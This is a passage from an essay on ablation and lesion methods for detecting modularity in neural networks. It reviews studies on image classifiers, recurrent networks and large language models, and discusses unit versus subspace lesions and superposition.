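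Because the network had not been trained to label images, Prince and colleagues trained a linear readout on its last hidden layer to classify images into the thousand ImageNet categories. The correct category was among the readout's top five predictions for 61.5% of images. They then set all face-selective units in the network to zero, and did the same in turn for the units selective for bodies, scenes and words.

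Ablating the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it harmed most. Ablating the scene units raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points, and the other groups showed similar contrasts. Prince and colleagues used one set of images to choose the ten categories and another to measure the damage, which avoids the selection problem in some earlier single-unit studies.

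Choosing ten categories out of a thousand still makes such a contrast easy to find. If two lesions each ruined an independent random 5% of categories, about 95% of the categories ruined by one would survive the other. Two other results strengthen the evidence. Across all thousand categories, the damage profiles of different lesions were unrelated on average, with a mean correlation of 0.02, and the profiles of the face and scene lesions had a correlation of −0.21. When Prince and colleagues silenced random groups of the same size, the damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories.

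Zeroing very active units can cause large shifts in later layers, and the random groups don't control for this. Replacing each unit's activity with its mean, or applying a shuffled change of the same size, would be a better control.

"Face module" would be too narrow a name for the face-selective units. ImageNet has no category for faces, and ablating these units most impaired recognition of dog breeds and of objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Ablating the word-selective units impaired recognition of insects as well as padlocks and wallets.

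Silencing a group reduced accuracy more for categories that had activated it more strongly in the intact network, with a mean correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. Activation accounts for about a third of the variation in damage. Prince and colleagues therefore describe the selective groups as facets of one shared code and reject a strict choice between modular and distributed coding. The lesion results fit this description well, since each group mattered most for a few categories and somewhat for many others.

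### Clusters of connections and learned masks

Researchers can also look for modules in the weights before measuring what any unit does. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* grouped units by either the strength of their connections or the correlation of their activity, then silenced the resulting clusters. Some clusters found from the weights alone mattered more to the network than random groups of units. Wiring is therefore some evidence of function in ordinary classifiers, though Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest it is not a reliable guide.

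Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that it may be a mistake to look for modules in clusters of units. Two functions can share a unit but use different weights into and out of it, in which case the unit does little more than pass signals along. Their method therefore searches for groups of weights.

They freeze a trained network and give each weight $i$ an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

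$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

They then train these numbers on one sub-task, with a penalty $\alpha\sum_i l_i$ that favours removing weights. After training, they keep every weight with a probability above one half. These weights form the mask and are enough to perform the sub-task. To test whether the network needs them, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, removing these weights and keeping all the others.

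One of their experiments produced an almost perfect double dissociation. Each network received four two-digit numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to return the last two digits of $a+b$ and of $c+d$. Both a feedforward network and a recurrent one, which processes its input over several time steps, learned the task without errors. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights removed | $a+b$, feedforward | $c+d$, feedforward | $a+b$, recurrent | $c+d$, recurrent |
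|---|---|---|---|---|
| those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Yet both parts perform addition, which the networks learned twice, once for each pair of numbers. Even a clean double dissociation can therefore separate two copies of the same function. In another experiment, networks added or multiplied the same two numbers and gave the answer through the same output units. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the operations are.

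They also applied masks to convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, they trained a mask on images of the other nine. Accuracy fell sharply on the excluded class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

Csordás and colleagues describe these weights as solely responsible for one class, which is a little too strong. The procedure removes any weight that the other nine classes don't need. A weight could normally help all ten classes and still be removed if the other nine had a substitute for it. The experiment does show that each class depends on weights that the other classes don't need.

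### Four domains in six language models

Han and colleagues looked for modules on a much larger scale. They gave six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. They chose these domains because each draws on a different network of regions in the human brain.

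Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the models' fully connected layers, Han and colleagues calculated the score

$$(z^{\text{original}}-z^{\text{alternative}})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activity on each problem and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that activity. The score estimates what swapping the neuron's activity would do, which saves running a separate experiment for each of more than a million neurons.

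For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Random sets would share only 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate. Even within a domain, tasks mostly rely on different top neurons.

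Han and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by silencing the top neurons for one task and measuring accuracy on another, for all 2,070 combinations. They never silenced a task's own top neurons when measuring its accuracy, which avoids the circularity of choosing units by their effect. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. The table breaks these losses down by domain.

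| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons silenced: loss on other tasks in the domain | Own neurons silenced: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons silenced: loss in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 points largely reflects formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. Language showed the clearest separation and social reasoning the weakest, with differences that were not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15). All six models showed the overall pattern, and it held for all three replacement values that Han and colleagues compared in one of the models.

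The separation between domains is sharpest among the most important neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, silencing the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points in other domains, a ratio of about 13. Silencing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. These models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons alongside others that serve several domains, with no sharp boundary between them.

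Tasks in the same domain also tend to share vocabulary, so the overlap might reflect subject matter rather than the reasoning the tasks require. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first repeated the overlap analysis in GPT-2 small, which did well on the language tasks (77% of pairs correct, where guessing gives 25%) but failed at the reasoning tasks (3 to 9%). Overlap in this model was still 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but the effect was weaker than in any of the large models and almost disappeared when they left out the language tasks.

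This evidence is weaker than it may appear because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both problems in a reasoning pair, so there was little correct reasoning to locate with the neuron scores. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. The comparison makes it unlikely that the tasks and method would produce four domains regardless of the model, but a large model could still group problems by subject matter in a way that GPT-2 can't.

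The second test addresses wording more directly. Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, from shared words to sentence meaning, and tried to recover the four domains from each measure. They scored the results from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for a perfect match. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, although this difference was smallest when the measure captured whole-sentence meaning.

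Neither test fully rules out an effect of the answers' form. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, and at least twelve of the 20 formal tasks have numbers as answers. Neurons that help write numbers could therefore appear in many of these tasks without contributing to reasoning. The format of the prompts may matter too. Seven physical and three social tasks begin with two worked examples, and the neurons for physical reasoning overlap most with those of other domains (4.7%). Giving arithmetic problems one-word answers such as "larger" or "smaller" would help separate reasoning from the form of the answer.

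### When a double dissociation misleads

Psychologists have long debated what double dissociations in patients reveal about the mind, and some of their objections apply to artificial networks, including that a double dissociation can arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, which it explains as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose the difference in damage between tasks A and B averages zero over many random lesions, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 1,000 lesions, the most extreme in each direction will typically harm one task by about 16 points more than the other. Reporting only those two lesions would suggest two modules.

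This is a serious problem for studies that pick out striking lesions, as Meyes and colleagues did with single units in 2019. It hardly affects the later studies of groups of units. Han and colleagues averaged over all combinations of tasks, Prince and colleagues measured damage on separate images, and Csordás and colleagues repeated their addition experiments ten times.

Plaut (1995) raises a more fundamental objection in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, he trained a network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. The network had feedforward connections, which pass activity from the spelling towards the meaning, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more features in their meanings than abstract words, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feedforward ones.

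| Damage | Words with the greater deficit |
|---|---|
| Feedforward connections | abstract |
| Recurrent connections | concrete |

The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although someone applying the usual reasoning would infer them. Both kinds of word used both pathways, in different proportions. Individual lesions had inconsistent effects, since random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit.

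Plaut's network still had two parts with different roles, and the lesions correctly indicated that the parts differ. But naming each part after the task that suffers most when that part is damaged would be a mistake. Chater concludes more broadly that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits and in light of other evidence.

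Plaut's objection applies directly to the work on faces and objects. Telling two faces apart requires finer distinctions than telling a chair from a dog, so a part that handles fine detail could look like a face module. The objection also applies to some of the language-model results. Han and colleagues found many language neurons in early layers, so grammar tasks might depend more on early processing of the text than reasoning tasks do. This explanation works less well for the separation among the three kinds of reasoning, because their neurons were concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

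Jonas and Kording (2016), in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that people already understand. They simulated the 6502, an old computer chip, in enough detail to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games and others were necessary for just one.

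A general-purpose processor has no parts reserved for particular games, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong from loading is not a "Donkey Kong transistor". It may take part in a basic operation that the other two games don't need while they load. If a fourth game used the same operation, the transistor would no longer appear specific to Donkey Kong. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that common methods of neuroscience would miss the processor's hierarchy of information processing.

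The objection is strongest when there are few tasks to compare. A weight that a network needs only for airplanes among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 might also be necessary for kites or helicopters, which the network never had to recognize. Prince and colleagues tested a thousand categories and found that their face-selective units also mattered for dogs and seat belts. Han and colleagues partly answer the objection by choosing neurons on one task and testing them on others. The neurons must therefore do something that several tasks in a domain share, but this could be as basic as writing a number.

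A double dissociation may also arise when two tasks are two points on a single continuum. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) argues that a single process can in principle explain any double dissociation between two regions and two conditions. Suppose a layer has units for different levels of brightness, and class A contains dark images and class B bright ones. Silencing the units for dark images impairs A, and silencing those for bright images impairs B. The common-pool proof doesn't rule out this case, because it assumes that the surviving units are interchangeable.

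The graded damage in Prince and colleagues' network fits a continuum, or several, at least as well as it fits separate modules. The four clusters of tasks in the language models look more like modules, but Han and colleagues chose tasks to represent four domains, and a continuum sampled at four places would also produce four clusters. Tasks that fall between the domains could help distinguish modules from a continuum. If physical and formal reasoning are separate modules, calculating the speed of a falling stone should depend mainly on neurons that serve one or the other, whereas on a continuum it should depend to a large extent on neurons that are important for neither.

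## Single units or directions: how the choice of axes changes the answer

A unit is one axis of a layer's activity space. Two functions can be independent and still lie along directions that mix many units. Silencing single units then harms both functions, and the network looks distributed even though removing one of those directions would separate them.

### Two functions in two units

Suppose a layer carries two unrelated yes-or-no signals, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1. Its two units, whose activity can be negative, mix them:

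$$u_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Later layers recover $a$ as $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, and use only the signs. Setting $u_1$ to zero turns the recovered values into $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$. Both are still correct when the signals differ, but both are zero in the half of cases where the signals are equal, so the network has to guess in those cases. Accuracy on each signal falls from 100% to 75%.

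To remove a direction instead of a unit, one subtracts the part of the activity $h$ that lies along it:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ is a list of weights, one per unit, scaled to length 1. With $v=(1,0)$, the lesion is ordinary ablation of unit 1. With $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, $h\cdot v$ equals $a$, so the lesion removes $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged.

| Removed | Accuracy on $a$ | Accuracy on $b$ |
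|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 50% | 100% |
| direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 100% | 50% |

A researcher who silenced units would find no modules here, and one who removed the two rotated directions would find two perfect ones.

### Whether unit axes are special

Rotating a layer's activity doesn't change a network's output if the later layers undo the rotation. *Network Dissection* (2017) writes a network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ computes the layer's activity and $g$ is everything after it. For any rotation $Q$, the function $g'(r)=g(Q^{\top}r)$ produces the same output from the rotated activity $r=Qf(x)$. We therefore can't tell from the output alone whether the units are the right axes.

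The ReLU makes the unit axes special because it acts on each unit separately. It turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activity by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a "privileged basis", and adds that features often don't line up with them.

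An early experiment suggested that single units were no more meaningful than random directions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the digits that most strongly activated single units of a trained classifier with those that most strongly activated random directions. In both cases, the digits in a set seemed to share meaningful properties, such as a diagonal stroke. This is a lenient test, since a person can find something in common among almost any handful of similar digits. *Network Dissection* instead rotated the axes in AlexNet by increasing amounts and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched a single axis. In the follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a complete random rotation significantly reduced interpretability in networks trained on places and on objects.

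Zhou and colleagues applied the same control to ablation. They randomly rotated the activity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and in a late part of ResNet18, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing a random direction harmed the worst-affected class less than silencing a unit did. Silencing a unit also hurt overall accuracy slightly more, but they had to magnify the scale a thousandfold to make that gap visible.

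A rotation preserves total squared activity, so removing a unit takes away as much activity as removing a random direction, averaged over the full set of each. The amount of activity removed therefore doesn't explain why units have a greater effect on single classes. Removing random directions also helps control for chance, because it changes some borderline answers too.

But random directions are a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction mixes all of them, with typical weights of about 1/16, and is unlikely to line up with any function. The result shows that unit axes are not arbitrary in these networks, but other axes could still be better.

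De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared units with random and optimised axes in 12 language models. To compare two models, they paired each unit of one with the best-correlated unit of the other, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference was small, but the correlation was higher for the units in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they found did much better than the units in every model and for every target, including human brain activity and linguistic features such as grammatical correctness.

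Units seem to be closer to the best axes in image networks than in language models. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the unit axes of separately trained image classifiers align better than chance, even across different architectures and training images. De Varda and colleagues cite later work in which the units of vision networks are much closer to the best rotation than those of language models.

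The answer also depends on the part of the network. De Varda and colleagues studied the transformers' running total, where no activation function acts on each unit separately. Single neurons do better inside the fully connected layers, where an activation function does act on each unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on four tasks. Sets of neurons, taken after the activation function, were about 100 times smaller than sets made from the same layers' outputs.

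Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are trained to imitate a fully connected layer using learned directions. In late layers, more than half of the active directions were close to a single neuron, with a cosine above 0.7. Such a direction can be up to about 46 degrees from the neuron, but random directions in such large spaces are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

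A network could also move a function off the unit axes during training. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity, for example, the penalty might only have rotated the selectivity away from the units. They searched for selective mixtures of units, and also compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity, penalised networks would have resembled ordinary ones as closely as they resembled each other. In ResNet18, the resemblance to ordinary networks was weaker than this at every penalty strength except the lowest, so the penalty had changed more than the axes.

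### Searching for axes that separate two functions

Saha and colleagues don't assume that units are the right axes. They search for axes along which two functions fail independently. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the new coordinates into three blocks:

$$z=Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the last holds everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in the original activity space. There are three levels of modularity, which differ in what $Q$ may do:

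| Level | What $Q$ may do | What the two functions occupy if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | reorder the units | separate groups of units |
| Orthogonal | rotate | subspaces at right angles |
| Linear | any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space | subspaces at any angle |

The levels are nested, since reordering is a special case of rotation (apart from possible mirror images) and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map. The linear level is needed when two functions lie along directions that are neither parallel nor at right angles, because no rotation can make both directions axes but a general linear map can. Suppose $a$ lies along (1, 0) and $b$ along (0.6, 0.8), and later layers can tell them apart. Removing the direction (1, 0) abolishes $a$ and spares $b$, while removing (0.6, 0.8) abolishes $b$ and spares $a$.

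For networks trained on explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A),y^A\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B),y^B\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs. The first two terms require each block to hold enough information for its own task, and the last keeps $Q$ within its level. The formula does not reward selective damage. However, every 100 rounds of training they also estimate how selective the damage would be, and they keep the version with the best estimate. This favours a dissociation somewhat, although they make the final measurement on new trials.

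In that measurement they run the whole network, set one block to zero at every time step, and convert the activity back with $Q^{-1}$. The double dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\big(0,\;\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A when the lesion targets A, and $c_A$ is the drop on A when the lesion targets B; $s_B$ and $c_B$ are the same quantities for task B. In the two-unit example, the index is $0.25-0.25=0$ for units and $0.5-0=0.5$ for the rotated directions. The index is stricter than the basic criterion for double dissociation. If the lesion targeting A lowers accuracy by 40 points on A and 10 on B, and the lesion targeting B lowers it by 20 on A and 15 on B, the results rule out a single common pool. Their index is still zero, because the smaller intended drop (15) is below the larger unintended one (20).

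### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 tasks from psychology and neuroscience. They focused on two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus units, whose activation function is a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh units, whose activity lies between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

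| Lesion | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by the task in which they vary more | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Unit ablation would correctly identify the softplus networks as modular but miss the modules in the tanh networks. The activation function therefore affects whether unit ablation can detect modules.

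The exact values are somewhat uncertain. A learned reordering of the tanh units raised the index only to 0.08, but 256 units can form too many groups to test them all, so a better grouping may exist. The search over linear maps is also imperfect, because every rotation is a permitted linear map and the best linear result for the softplus networks therefore can't be lower than 0.73.

Rotating the axes is not always enough to separate the functions. In another experiment, tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicated which of the two to report. Neither groups of units nor rotated subspaces gave an index much above zero at any size tested, but a linear map with 15 dimensions for each function gave 0.28. The intact networks were right 87% of the time and guessing gives 50%, so the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37.

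| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 87% | 87% |
| motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| everything else | 72% | 72% |

The last row shows that the separation is incomplete. Removing the remaining dimensions reduced performance on both functions by about 15 points, so the networks also relied on activity that the two functions shared.

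### Could a flexible map create the separation?

In some layers, a researcher could use a linear map to find separate "modules" almost regardless of how the network works. In a classifier's last hidden layer, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the units' activities, plus a constant. With 512 units and ten classes, the ten sets of weights will almost always be linearly independent (none is a mixture of the others). A linear map can then include all ten weighted sums among its coordinates. Setting the coordinate for the digit seven to zero removes the evidence for sevens and leaves the other nine scores unchanged. This dissociation would show little more than that the network has ten outputs. The limit on stretching would rule it out only if the weights of two classes were nearly parallel.

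The recurrent networks are a better test, because both tasks use the same outputs and each lesion also affects later time steps through the activation function. The tanh result for the pair of unrelated tasks doesn't depend on a very flexible map, since a rotation, which preserves all distances, already gave 0.37.

For the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues also compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The average index was 0.26 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. This is a weak control because random directions are easy to beat. New maps trained on shuffled targets had an index of 0.01. That rules out a separation made from noise, but there is no particular reason to expect a subspace trained on meaningless targets to matter for either task.

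Related tasks are the most convincing control. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In another, it made the same comparison either alone or while ignoring a second set of stimuli. Both pairs used real tasks, but the highest index with the map in any setting was 0.05 for softplus networks and 0.002 for tanh networks. The method can therefore give a negative result when two functions share most of their computation, as a test for modules should.

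### Content and style in image models

Saha and colleagues then looked for separate subspaces for content (what a picture shows) and style (how it is painted) in trained image models. They combined each of 800 photographs with the style of each of 800 paintings to make 640,000 training images. The training objective pulls versions of the same scene together in the content subspace, and pulls different scenes in the same style together in the style subspace.

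For testing, they combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many had the same style. This is the neighbourhood hit with $k=99$ and styles in place of classes. The style ratio divides the score in the style subspace by the score in the content subspace. The content ratio counts neighbours with the same content instead, and divides the score in the content subspace by the score in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

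| Model | Reordered units: style, content | Rotation: style, content | Linear map: style, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (a transformer) | 1.1, 1.0 | 7.2, 2.6 | 16.1, 5.3 |
| VGG-19 | 1.4, 1.1 | 3.5, 1.6 | 9.9, 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Most of the models resembled Swin-Base and VGG-19, with little separation between groups of units and much more between subspaces. The ResNets were the main exception. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly, but their content ratios were also close to 1. Convolution can't be the reason, since VGG-19 is also convolutional. The search may also have failed to find a separation that exists.

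Random content and style labels gave ratios close to 1 for Swin-Base. The method also correctly did not separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, since the content determines the digit.

The evidence for these models is weaker than for the recurrent networks because it comes from retrieval (finding similar images), not damage to behaviour. The paper's results on language models, where grammar and meaning separated much better into subspaces than into groups of units, have the same weakness. Retrieval shows that a subspace contains mostly one kind of information, but not that the network depends on it. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace to see whether object recognition fails while texture judgements remain intact.

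In each of their own motion and colour networks, they found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion. This direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### More features than units

Rotations and other linear maps can separate at most as many independent coordinates as a layer has units. Networks may represent more features than that by giving them overlapping directions, an idea known as superposition.

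Suppose two units carry three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer has one ReLU neuron per feature, which measures how far the activity extends in that direction. If only one feature is present, its neuron receives 1 and the others receive −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. If two are present, each of their neurons receives only 0.5. The overlap therefore does little harm as long as features rarely occur together.

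Silencing unit 1 abolishes the first feature and weakens the other two by a quarter. Silencing unit 2 leaves the first feature intact but gives the other two the same activity, (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable. Unit 1 carries part of all three features, so these results don't show that unit 1 belongs to the first feature and unit 2 to the others. No linear map can give each of the three features its own coordinate, because there are only two coordinates.

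Superposition describes how features share a layer's dimensions, and modularity describes which functions can fail independently. Saha and colleagues point out that establishing one neither proves nor rules out the other. For example, many overlapping features could serve function A in one subspace while many others serve function B in another.

### Removing one direction from a language model

Removing a direction can also reveal a feature that many units carry redundantly. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words. Silencing its output changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats.

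He then removed the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output. This increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length, with a larger effect on function words. Removing a direction that marked sentence boundaries increased the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one.

Oskin's explanation is that training spreads each feature over many units. If 100 units each contribute 1% of a feature along the same direction, silencing one removes 1% of the feature, but removing the direction removes all of it. He concludes that researchers who ablate single units in a redundant network will systematically underestimate what matters.

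The explanation is plausible, but the factor of 148 is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing one random direction from 768 dimensions should do very little, so even a modest loss could be many times larger. The directions had equal length, but the model's activity may not have varied equally along them. A direction that carried a tenth of the layer's squared activity would carry about 77 times as much as the average direction. Removing a direction with similar activity but unrelated content would be a fairer comparison. The result also comes from a single training run of a model with an unusual design.

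Single directions can be redundant too. In the recurrent networks, removing the best motion direction had almost no effect, but removing a 15-dimensional subspace brought performance on motion close to guessing. Jiang also had to remove many directions from his sequence models before their accuracy collapsed. A harmless lesion to one direction is therefore no better evidence that a network doesn't use a feature than a harmless lesion to one unit.
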